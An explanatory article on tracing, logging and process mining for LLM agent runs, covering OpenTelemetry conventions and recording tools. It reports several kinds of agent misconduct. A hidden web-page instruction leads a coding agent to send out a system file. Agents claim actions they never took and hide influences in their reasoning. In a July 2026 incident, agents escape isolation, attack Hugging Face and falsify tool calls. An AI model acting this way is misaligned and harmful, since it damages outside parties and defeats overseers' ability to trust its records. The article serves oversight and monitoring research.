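# Testing, logging and process mining for LLM agent traces, and why the tooling is still immature

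## Agent runs and the records they leave

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. A run is one execution of the agent, from the request to the final answer or stop. Extra code in or around the program, called instrumentation, can record each operation during a run, and this record is a trace. Developers read traces to find bugs, compare versions of an agent and establish what it did. Anyone with thousands of traces can also try process mining, a family of methods that use computer records to reconstruct how work is actually done.

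People often complain that the tools for testing, logging and mining agent traces are immature, but for different reasons. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, compare agent software to Unix before the POSIX standard, with dozens of frameworks and protocols but no consensus on the basic abstractions. If they are right, the field mostly lacks agreement, which time and committee work could supply. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Agent System Operations*, consider the data that agents now emit often unreliable, incomplete or "semantically insufficient", and a shared format alone would not fix that.

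### The agent loop

The program first sends the model a text containing the agent's instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request. The model can only produce text, so it requests a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in an agreed structure. The program then runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. If the model produces an ordinary answer instead, the program delivers it and stops. Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model also writes a short "thought" before each action, giving a reason for it.

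A programmer can, in principle, find out what a conventional program does with a given input by reading its source code. An agent's source code contains little of interest beyond the loop and the list of tools. The model determines the order of the steps during the run, and Steinder and Franke point out that nobody knows a run's length, cost or path in advance. The steps are lost unless something records them as they happen.

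An agent's final answer is a poor substitute for the full record of its run, because "I have refunded €80 to your card" reads the same whether or not the agent looked at the refund policy first. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tried to measure how much is missed without that record. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. They then had GPT-5 read the full record of each run and check for six kinds of violation, including breaking a rule, misstating a rule, inventing data and claiming an action the agent never took. GPT-5 found at least one violation in between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes.

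Those percentages need care because they count a misquoted rule the same as a forbidden refund, and because GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as the others. The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and upheld the flag on roughly 94 or 95% of them, which suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones, but a score based only on the outcome would miss such violations with any model.

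### One refund, span by span

In an invented example, a customer writes to a shop that the headphones in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The order contains the headphones at €80 and a carrying case at €20. The shop's agent has four tools: one looks up orders, one fetches the refund policy, one issues refunds and one e-mails customers.

The trace of a run consists of spans, each one a timed operation. *AgentOps* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2024) lists the usual fields of a span, including a name, a start time, a duration, inputs and outputs, any errors, and the identifier of a parent span. The root span has no parent and covers the run from start to finish.

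| Span | Parent | Duration | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent run | none | 9.0 s | Customer's message | "I have refunded €80 to your card." |
| 2. Model call | 1 | 1.4 s | Instructions, tool descriptions, customer's message | Request to look up order 4417 |
| 3. Tool: look up order | 1 | 0.2 s | Order 4417 | Headphones €80, case €20; delivered 12 days ago; card payment |
| 4. Model call | 1 | 1.1 s | Text so far, plus the order | Request for the policy on faulty goods |
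| 5. Tool: check policy | 1 | 0.3 s | "Faulty goods" | Within 30 days of delivery, refund the price of the faulty item |
| 6. Model call | 1 | 1.9 s | Text so far, plus the policy | Request to refund €80 on order 4417 |
| 7. Tool: issue refund | 1 | 0.8 s | Order 4417, €80 | "Refund accepted" |
| 8. Call to payment service | 7 | 0.7 s | Card reference, €80 | Success code 200 |
| 9. Model call | 1 | 1.2 s | Text so far, plus "Refund accepted" | Request to e-mail the customer |
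| 10. Tool: notify customer | 1 | 0.4 s | Address, text of the e-mail | "Sent" |
| 11. Model call | 1 | 1.5 s | Text so far, plus "Sent" | The final answer |

The five model calls take 7.1 of the 9 seconds. The four tools take 1.7 seconds, including the payment call nested inside one of them, and the agent's own code takes the remaining 0.2. Speeding up the order database would therefore do little to make the agent faster.

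The parent column records only that one operation ran inside another, as the payment call (8) ran inside the refund tool (7), not why anything happened. The refund tool and the model call that requested it (6) are siblings under the root, so a reader can connect them only by matching "refund €80" in the model call's output with the tool's input. Without inputs and outputs, the trace would be eleven names with timings, and a reader couldn't tell a justified refund from an arbitrary one.

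Other developers would draw the tree differently. Dong and colleagues propose separate spans for reasoning, planning, workflows and tasks, with tool calls nested inside the tasks. This agent has no separate planning stage to record, and two teams could reasonably disagree about what to call its steps. Semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields of spans, exist because of such disagreements.

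### Logs, transcripts, metrics, and two kinds of trace

A plain log is a series of timestamped messages, such as "14:02:11 refund accepted, order 4417". OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that develops a common standard for such data, and its *Observability primer* notes that log messages don't necessarily belong to any particular request. When a hundred runs overlap, their lines interleave, and a reader can't tell from the refund line which model call came before it in the same run. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a trace as roughly a collection of structured logs with context and hierarchy added. Each of these structured logs is a span, which carries the identifier of its trace and, unless it is the root, the identifier of its parent span.

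A chat transcript holds the messages that the customer and the agent exchanged. Here it contains two messages and omits the ten operations between them. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as refunds per hour or the share of calls that fail. It can show that refunds doubled on Tuesday, but somebody has to read the runs to find out why.

One conversation can also produce several traces. *Spans, Traces, and Sessions*, documentation from the tracing-tool vendor Arize, treats a session as the whole conversation and a trace as a single turn of it. If the customer writes back to ask about the carrying case, the second request starts a second trace. Someone who opens only that trace will see the agent discussing a €20 case, but not the earlier exchange about the broken headphones.

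In process mining, "trace" instead means the ordered list of activities that one case went through. The refund run would become *look up order, check policy, issue refund, notify customer*. This list leaves out the nesting, and it leaves out the model calls because somebody decided they weren't business steps. "Sequence" is a safer name for it. Other terms vary too. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Eder and colleagues, 2025) notes that LangSmith, a commercial tracing product, uses "run" for what OpenTelemetry calls a span.

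### When every step reports success

Suppose that in span 6 the model had generated a refund request for €100, the value of the whole order. The payment service checks that the card exists and that the refund doesn't exceed the original payment. Both checks pass, so it credits the card and returns its success code. The e-mail goes out, every span ends without an error, and the customer has been refunded €20 too much.

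A success code shows only that the service carried out the request it received, not that the model had chosen the right request in the previous step. A span's status field is just as limited. OpenTelemetry allows three values: *Error*; *Ok*, for a span that a developer has explicitly marked as successful; and the default, *Unset*, which means that the operation finished without an error.

Ordinary software has this problem as well. The OpenTelemetry primer gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always add the black shoes to the cart when the user clicks on them. With agents, though, the faulty decision may be text that the model generated during the run, and it may not recur on the next one.

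Wang and colleagues give two examples that look alike and, I'd stress the difference, are not.

 

In one run, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no new slot. In another, a reimbursement agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. All the calls succeed in both runs. A simple rule could catch the first error from the trace, because two tool calls are in the wrong order. In the second run the calls are in the right order, so even with a complete trace, someone or something has to judge what counts as a conference activity. Better tools can plausibly take care of ordering errors, but they won't remove the need for that kind of judgement.

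### What people use the record for

A developer debugging a single run needs the full input and output of every step, the links between steps, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. Broken links make debugging harder. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents whose traces let its builders connect a wrong answer to the routing decision, tool call or model call behind it. But each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request from one agent to the next has to join the logs first.

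Monitoring of live runs needs to be fast more than deep, because a warning is most useful before the damage is done. Wang and colleagues tested this on 32 small simulated tasks, such as refunds and configuration changes, with three repetitions of each. They planted a bad decision in 72 of the 96 runs, and some of the actions had effects that no later correction could undo. When a repair step ran only after a run had failed, the share of correct final results rose from 25 to 99%, but the share of runs without an unsafe action stayed at 50%. A monitor that could interrupt the agent midway raised the share without an unsafe action to 87.5%. It caught all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs, though it is unlikely to do as well on real traffic. Timing matters even with a less accurate monitor, because a correct diagnosis can't recover money that has already been paid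 out.

To test an agent before release, a tester needs records that can be compared. The old and new versions must run the same task from the same starting state, and the tester needs a way to decide which runs passed. For the refund agent, the tester could check that the payment database contains a single refund of €80 and that the trace shows a policy lookup before the refund. Each version needs more than one run, because an agent can take different paths on identical requests.

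An auditor may need to examine a particular run months later, perhaps after a complaint. The record of that run must still exist, complete and unaltered, and show who authorised what. Dong and colleagues point out that responsibility for an agent's behaviour may be shared among its owner, the supplier of the model and the suppliers of its tools. The agent's own explanations are weak evidence in a dispute over responsibility. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026), a draft proposal to the body that standardises internet protocols, would require systems to label these explanations as self-reported and would forbid treating them as an authoritative account of what the model computed.

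These needs conflict. Recording full inputs and outputs helps the developer, but it also stores customers' addresses and complaints. Keeping only a sample of runs is enough for monitoring averages, but it doesn't help an auditor who needs a run outside the sample.

### Two older traditions, and a new name

The idea of a trace made up of spans comes from distributed tracing, which engineers developed for large internet services. A single web search may pass through many programs on many machines, and when it is slow, engineers can't find the cause in any one machine's log. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) presented the system Google built to trace such requests. It attaches an identifier to a request at the start and passes it along with every further call, so that a collector can later assemble the records into a tree.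 Dapper followed two earlier tracing systems, Magpie and X-Trace, and its designers credited part of its success to sampling and to instrumenting only a few common libraries. Even with sampling, it produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day, according to *Paper*, a summary on the High Scalability blog.

Process mining grew out of research on office workflow systems in the late 1990s and 2000s, and its best-known figure is the Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst. It uses records that business software already keeps, such as that a clerk created an order on Monday, a manager approved it on Tuesday and the warehouse shipped it on Friday. Analysts arrange these entries into an event log, a table that lists each event's case, activity and time. An algorithm can then use thousands of cases to map the paths that orders actually took, which may differ a good deal from the procedure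 in the company's manual.

An engineer with a tracing tool typically opens one slow request and studies its timings, while a process analyst seldom looks at a single case and cares more about the order of the steps than about how long they take. People working with agents have reason to want both kinds of analysis. A trace of one run shows only one instance of an agent's flow, but in a survey of 38 practitioners, most of them from research departments, Moshkovich and colleagues found that 76% put understanding that flow first among their analytics needs.

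"AgentOps" has become a name for running and maintaining agents. Dong and colleagues used it in November 2024 for an adaptation of DevOps, which combines software development with day-to-day operation. They reviewed 17 tools, one of which was already called AgentOps, and found tracing in all of them. In *A Survey on AgentOps*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless believed they were the first to propose the concept systematically. In their 2026 successor survey, they acknowledge the earlier work and divide AgentOps into monitoring, detecting anomalies, locating the root cause and repairing the fault. They also distinguish it from "AgenticOps", in which agents look after other computer systems.

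## Shared formats for agent traces

Two shops could run identical refund agents and still record their traces in incompatible formats. One shop's software might store the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) under `tokens_in`, and the other's under `prompt_size`. A dashboard that adds up `tokens_in` would miss the second shop's tokens. Semantic conventions are meant to prevent such mismatches, as is the XES format for event logs in process mining.

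A common format saves more work as the number of tools grows. Ten agent frameworks and five analysis programs may need fifty converters if they share no format. A common format reduces that to fifteen pieces of code, ten that write the format and five that read it.

Teams need to agree on what their trace data means as well as how to send it. OpenTelemetry has a protocol for moving spans between systems, but Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the vendor TrueFoundry, points out that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and disagree about what a model call means. Developers working on Drupal, a system for building websites, had a simpler version of this problem, because their module already sent OpenTelemetry spans but used home-made names such as `provider` and `token_usage`. Drupal's *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*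 proposes sending the standard names alongside the old ones until the developers can drop the old ones.

### Agents, workflows, models and tools

OpenTelemetry set up a working group on generative AI in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide by the database vendor Greptime. The group started with single model calls and added agents later. Its conventions record the type of each operation in the field `gen_ai.operation.name`, and four of the field's values cover most of what an agent does.

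| Value | What the span covers | Spans in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | An agent's work on one request | 1 |
| `invoke_workflow` | A series of steps that a developer laid out beforehand | None |
| `chat` | One call to a model | 2, 4, 6, 9, 11 |
| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool | 3, 5, 7, 10 |

The payment call (8) is an ordinary network request, for which OpenTelemetry has older conventions.

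OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every span for a model call to record the operation and the provider, as well as the requested model and the conversation's identifier if the instrumentation knows them. The maintainers recommend several more fields, including the numbers of input and output tokens, the reason the model stopped, and the model that actually answered. A developer who wants to know why an agent's behaviour changed overnight needs that last field because, in Greptime's example, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` may answer a request for `gpt-4o`.

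In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the agent span shares many of these fields and adds the agent's name, identifier and version. A tool span can hold the tool's name, a call identifier, the arguments and the result.

### Message content is off by default

By default, a program that follows the conventions records none of the text that the customer or the model wrote. An older version of the conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, lists privacy and size among the reasons for letting developers turn content recording off. Developers who want the text can put it on the span, where anyone with access to the trace can read it, or store it separately and put only a reference on the span. Greptime reports that the conventions recommend separate storage for sensitive or high-volume production data.

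The text goes into three fields: the system instructions, the messages sent to the model, and the messages it returned. Each message has a role, such as user or assistant, and a list of parts. A part may be plain text, a request for a tool or a tool's response. In the refund run, the model's request would be a part with the tool's name, its arguments and a call identifier. The tool span can carry the same identifier.

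The shared identifier fixes a weakness of the refund trace, in which a reader had to match "refund €80" in one span with "€80" in another. But the model call's copy of the identifier is inside the message content. If a developer follows the privacy default and leaves content switched off, only the tool span keeps its identifier, and the trace loses the most direct link between a decision and the action that followed it.

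### From version 1.37 to version 1.41

Every release from 1.37 to 1.41, over 2025 and the first half of 2026, changed the generative AI conventions. Greptime lists the changes, of which these are the main ones:

| Version | Changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New way of recording chat history; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Evaluation results; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
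| 1.39 | Conventions for the Model Context Protocol |
| 1.40 | Retrieval spans; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Reasoning tokens; workflow spans; separate definitions for remote and local agents |

Before version 1.37, instrumentation produced a separate event for each chat message, and people found the many events from long conversations hard to search. Version 1.37 replaced these events with the three content fields.

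Version 1.39 added conventions for connecting traces across the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an agent use tools that run on a separate server. Previously, the agent and the server produced separate traces with nothing to connect them. Under the new conventions, the agent's program sends the trace's identifier with the tool request, so the server's span can appear beneath the agent's in the same trace. This only works if both sides have instrumentation that passes the identifier on.

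Version 1.41 added a separate count for reasoning tokens, which a model uses to work through a problem before it answers. These tokens are still included in the output total. The same version split the agent span, whose single definition had covered both remote agents on somebody else's server and local agents inside the developer's own program. A developer calling a remote agent may see only the request and the reply, but can record a local agent's model and tool calls.

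OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that instrumentation written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing its old field names unless a developer opts in to the new ones. This protects dashboards from sudden breakage, but two up-to-date programs can send different names for the same field. Renaming fields afterwards won't always reconcile them. In *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of fields, the model company xAI has the value `xai` under the old `gen_ai.system` and `x_ai` under the new `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a converter that changes only the field's name will split xAI's calls into two providers.

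### No stable version so far

In May 2026 the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry declared the project as a whole ready for widespread production use (*Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation*, CNCF, 2026). But OpenTelemetry's own pages marked its generative AI conventions "Development", and the only stable fields on a model-call span were general ones for errors and network addresses.

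OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions out of its main collection and into a separate repository, which its short notice *Moved* links to. By late November 2026, the main field list marked every current `gen_ai` field as moved. Boyu Wang dates the move to June, with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, and says it was meant to let the generative AI part change on its own schedule. The new repository already existed in May, when it had 123 open issues.

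None of the project's pages described here marks a `gen_ai` field as stable or announces a release of the new collection by December 2026. The last explicit check for a release was on 21 August, when Boyu Wang found none and the status was still "Development". A release in the autumn remains possible, but OpenTelemetry's notice and field list show no sign of one.

### One tool call under two conventions

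Arize, the tracing vendor, publishes a rival convention called OpenInference. Its spans are OpenTelemetry spans with different field names, so both kinds can travel over the same connection and arrive in the same database. The refund tool call would look like this under each, using OpenInference's names as they stood in 2025:

| Information | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` = `execute_tool` | `openinference.span.kind` = `TOOL` |
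| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` = `issue_refund` | `tool.name` = `issue_refund` |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` = order 4417, €80 | `input.value` = order 4417, €80 |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` = "Refund accepted" | `output.value` = "Refund accepted" |

OpenInference uses the same two fields for the input and output of any operation, which makes it easy to list each step's input and output. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for tool arguments and model messages, so the field name alone identifies the kind of content. A converter needs only a short list of replacements for this span.

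Other spans are harder to convert. OpenInference's `CHAIN` kind can mark the start of an application or a small link between two steps, and only some of those spans correspond to an OpenTelemetry workflow. The defaults also differ. Arize's instrumentation recorded inputs and outputs unless a developer hid them, but OpenTelemetry's default settings left that text out, and a converter can't restore it.

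OpenTelemetry began in 2019 as a merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two overlapping projects that had split their community. Its disagreement with OpenInference over field names looks similar, and a committee could probably settle most of it.

### Converting what already exists

Researchers often have to work with traces that follow neither convention. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, compares several ways of converting such traces to a common format.

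The Agent Data Protocol (ADP) uses fixed rules, written for each source dataset, to convert actions (such as clicks or commands) and observations into a standard set of types. AgentRx, which diagnoses failed runs, also converts its input to a common form first. Fixed rules are easy to inspect, but each unsupported format needs a new set.

VCC is designed like a compiler. It splits the raw trace into small recognisable pieces, then parses them into an intermediate representation in which each element has a type, such as a message or a tool call. It then produces different views from that representation. For the refund run, one view might show only the four tools and another the whole exchange with the customer. The views link to the underlying trace, so a reader can go from a summary back to the original record. New views can reuse the parsed trace, but each new source format needs its own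 code for splitting and parsing.

FOAP relies more on a language model. It accepts events without knowing their format beforehand, and the model helps convert them into standard records while the agent is still running. FOAP also keeps the raw events, so a later reader can check a doubtful conversion against the original. This approach tolerates changes in format better than fixed rules do. In tests of a prototype, though, fewer conversions succeeded as the events became more varied, which is also when writing rules by hand is most tedious. Processing slowed down when there were more simultaneous or more complex events.

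Wang, Sun and colleagues don't report success rates for any of the three. A success rate might not show whether the records are accurate, because a converter can produce a valid record from every event and still fill it with the wrong information.

### The same field with different contents

Wang, Sun and colleagues distinguish structural uniformity, in which records have the same form, from semantic equivalence, in which they mean the same thing. In their reading, the converters achieve much more structural uniformity than semantic equivalence. OpenTelemetry's field list contains some good examples of this gap.

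The field `gen_ai.workflow.name` can hold the name of the first chain in LangChain or the name of the crew in CrewAI. Both are popular agent frameworks, but a chain is a series of linked steps and a crew is a team of agents, so an analyst who counts workflows across the two will be mixing different things. Evaluation scores have a similar problem. The maintainers warn that a score of 1 may mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so they provide a separate text label.

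Even token counts can differ depending on whether a library includes cached tokens. In an example from Greptime, a model call has 2,841 input tokens, of which 1,523 came from a cache the provider had stored earlier. OpenTelemetry's rules include cached tokens in the total. A library that copied a provider's count of uncached tokens would put 1,318 in the same field, making the call look less than half as large.

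The maintainers can reduce these differences with stricter definitions and better checks. They already have a program, Weaver, that checks whether an instrumentation's data follows the conventions. It can catch a misspelled field or a number stored as text, but it would not flag the value 1,318, which is correctly formatted.

A general convention for agents also cannot settle what a particular business means by its own terms. Suppose two shops both have a tool called `issue_refund`, which returns "Refund accepted". In one shop, this means the payment service has credited the card. In the other, it means the tool has queued the refund for a manager, who may still refuse it. The two spans can match in every field, so anyone comparing the shops' refund rates would still have to find out how each tool works.

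### The case for letting the format change

Defenders of the unfinished conventions can reply that agents are still changing too. If OpenTelemetry had frozen its fields in 2024, its standard would have covered single model calls but not agents or reasoning tokens. It would have needed an extension as soon as MCP spread in 2025. Since the move to the new repository, the maintainers have also defined operations for planning and for an agent's memory. Frameworks change as well. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that each new framework takes substantial time to map, test and maintain. The project is trying out a team of agents for much of that work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

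The reply is convincing for additions, which leave old traces readable, but weaker for renamings. Nothing about agents required `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` to become `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, or `xai` to become `x_ai`, though the new names may well be clearer. Each renaming makes it harder to compare this month's runs with last year's, which is a problem for those who adopted the conventions early. Greptime, which sells a database for the resulting data, calls building on the conventions now "a reasonable bet". Boyu Wang is more cautious and advises pinning the version in use and testing which fields the software really sends.

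The maintainers could declare a small core of fields stable, such as the operation, the model and the token counts, and leave the agent spans open to change. A single span can already contain both stable and unfinished fields. But it isn't obvious which fields are ready. The input-token count looks like one of the safest candidates, yet version 1.40 still had to add a guide to calculating it for Anthropic's models.

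## What a trace records and what it misses

Even if every team used the same format, each would still have to decide how much of a run to record. The refund trace has eleven spans but no token counts, so the shop's accountant couldn't work out what the run cost. It also doesn't show who authorized the agent to pay out €80.

A trace is complete for a given question if someone can answer that question from it without guessing, so the same trace can be complete for one question and useless for another.

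| Question about the refund | What the record must contain | In the refund trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Which step was slow? | Duration of each span | Yes |
| Was €80 the right amount? | The order, the policy and the refund request | Yes |
| What did the run cost? | Token counts and the model's prices | No |
| Who authorised the refund? | The account the agent used, its permissions, and who granted them | No |
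| Why did the model choose €80? | A true account of the model's reasoning | No |
| Did the agent do anything else? | A record made outside the agent's code | No |

In their survey of agent logs, Wang, Sun and colleagues argue that the number of fields in a trace is a poor measure of its quality. They also warn that no later analysis can faithfully recover evidence that the program failed to save. They propose experiments that withhold one kind of record at a time to see which analyses suffer. Developers could then use the results to choose which fields to record, instead of guessing.

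### Recording from inside the code

Developers usually record an agent by adding code to its program or framework. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that adds this code automatically. The package replaces each of the agent's public functions, such as `issue_refund`, with a wrapper that records the time and a summary of the arguments, runs the original function, then records the duration and a summary of the result. If the function fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on, so the agent behaves as it would have without the package.

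AgentTrace sorts its records into three "surfaces". The operational surface holds function calls. The cognitive surface holds prompts, model outputs and any reasoning the package extracts from them. The contextual surface holds requests to databases and outside services, which OpenTelemetry's instrumentation captures by patching common Python libraries. Records on all three surfaces share a trace identifier, so a reader can see a model's plan next to the database query that followed it.

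A recorder inside the agent's program can link a call to the refund tool and to the model output that came before it. But it only covers the functions and libraries someone has wrapped. If the agent runs a command that starts another program, the trace may contain the command but nothing the second program did. Summarising the call's arguments is also risky, because a summary that gives only their number and type would omit the refund amount of €80.

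AgentTrace also lets the agent carry on when logging fails. A shop would probably want this so it can keep serving customers, but an auditor might prefer the agent to stop rather than pay a refund without a record. AlSayyad and colleagues claim minimal overhead but report no measurements, so their paper is more useful as a description of how such a recorder can work than as evidence of its performance.

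### Recording at the boundary

Agent frameworks change often, but every agent must go through the operating system to open a file, start a program or reach the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore records activity at the boundary between the agent and the operating system. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's core, or kernel, so nobody has to change the agent's code.

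The kernel can show that a program opened a file, but not what the agent was trying to do. For that, AgentSight reads the text that passes between the agent and the model. This text is encrypted in transit, so AgentSight reads it on the agent's machine, at the library functions that encrypt outgoing messages and decrypt incoming ones. Each call to the model contains the whole text so far, so AgentSight captures a lot.

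AgentSight then has to match the model's messages with the system events. It uses three clues:

- **Process lineage.** AgentSight notes whenever one program starts another, so it can follow a chain of programs back to the agent.
- **Timing.** It looks for system events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response.
- **Matching text.** It checks whether a file name, web address or command in the response turns up in a later system event.

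Suppose the model asks to run `tests.py`, and 200 milliseconds later a program that the agent started opens that file. The file name, the timing and the process lineage all link the program's action to the model's request. Zheng and colleagues overstate the case when they say that such signals "definitively establish causal relationships". A script started by the agent might wait ten minutes and then delete a file whose name never appeared in the model's response. Process lineage would still connect the deletion with the agent, but not with a particular decision. If a tool runs on somebody else's server, the agent's machine can record the connection but not what the server does.

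In the last stage, a second language model reads the combined log as a security analyst would and returns an assessment with a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the attack with high confidence. In the second case, AgentSight identified a research agent that kept repeating the same failing search. In the third, 3,153 events from six coding agents showed that the agents were delaying each other by locking files. These cases demonstrate the system, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many attacks it would miss or how often it would flag a harmless run.

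They did measure the delay, running Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, three times on each of three tasks with and without AgentSight:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's claimed overhead of less than 3% holds for the average (2.9%) but not for the first two tasks. A difference of 1.1 seconds could also be chance, since there were only three runs and the agent's speed varies anyway. The figures cover running time but not the cost of the second model.

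### What researchers' logging systems leave out

To see whether such gaps are common, Wang, Sun and colleagues searched digital libraries for terms such as "agent logging" and found 117 candidate papers. They kept those that dealt directly with the records of LLM agents, made a substantial contribution and gave enough detail for comparison. They then checked major conferences and journals, added some papers by hand, and ended up with 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026. They left out industrial documentation and papers that only introduced a tool, so the survey is a better guide to research than to what companies run.

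Their comparison of logging methods is based on just 16 of the 90. They asked ten yes-or-no questions about each method. Three were about where it records (across a whole run, at individual calls, or in messages between agents and other components). Five were about what it records (context, inputs and results, timings and costs, reasoning, and permissions). The last two were about whether it works from inside the agent's software or at a boundary.

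Most of the methods record traces from inside the agent, and they commonly save inputs, outputs and timings. Fewer save reasoning or permissions, and coverage of links between agents is patchy. A method may also be counted as recording something that it captures only some of the time. AgentTrace, for example, counts as recording reasoning, but it does so only when the model's output contains a marked reasoning section.

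Inputs and outputs are easy to save because they pass through the recorder on every call. Permissions are usually stored in another system, and somebody has to attach them to the action when it happens. One surveyed method puts a shared gateway between agents and their tools to link each action to its authorisation and to whoever delegated the task. With a similar gateway, the shop could record that the agent used a particular service account, that the account could refund up to €200, and that the head of customer service had set this limit.

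Missing links between agents are also a practical problem, which developers can fix without new discoveries about language models. For instance, *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* notes that its agents could pass a trace's context along with each request, so that nobody would have to join separate logs afterwards.

Combining records from inside the agent with records from its boundary takes more work. An event at the boundary carries little information about the agent, so linking the two requires identifiers that appear in both. Wang, Sun and colleagues found only a few methods that used both.

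### Reasoning as evidence

Better logging tools help less with capturing a model's reasoning, because even a perfect tool can save only the text the model writes, and that text may not describe the computation that produced the action.

Sometimes a trace contains no reasoning text, because the model went straight to a tool request or its provider withheld the reasoning. The Watson system tries to reconstruct possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Wang, Sun and colleagues rightly distinguish such reconstructions from anything the agent emitted. A reconstruction may help a developer look for a bug, but it is a guess, and an auditor would be wrong to treat it as part of the original record.

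The saved text may also be only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have given customers summaries in place of the raw text for some models. A summary can omit the sentence in which the model considered breaking a rule, and a developer without the original can't check whether anything was left out.

Even raw reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, someone reading the trace would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that changed it.

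These are older models answering short questions, and a hint can influence a short answer without the model having to write about it. On long tasks, a model has more reason to write its plans down. The agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 were often frank. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Many agents that recognised the limits of their task went on anyway. A passage like that is strong evidence that the agent had registered the limit, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it hadn't.

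### The Hugging Face investigation

The incident began when OpenAI ran a large number of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, many of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI.

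The investigators had more evidence than most could expect to get. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which they assembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the raw reasoning, and many of these were millions of tokens long.

With two records, they could check one against the other. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of what had happened on the board. They would have found it much harder to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts alone.

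The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which ordinary spans would have recorded. The investigators had to reconstruct these times, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An attack involving hundreds of agents is hard to follow without knowing which agent acted first.

Some of the records were also false. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately misrepresented. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but their automated search had missed at least one known case, and they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that hosted the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way,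 but they couldn't rule it out. A record is better evidence if the agent can't write to it, which is an argument for recording at a boundary that the agent doesn't control.

#### Reading a thousand transcripts

Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Around 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

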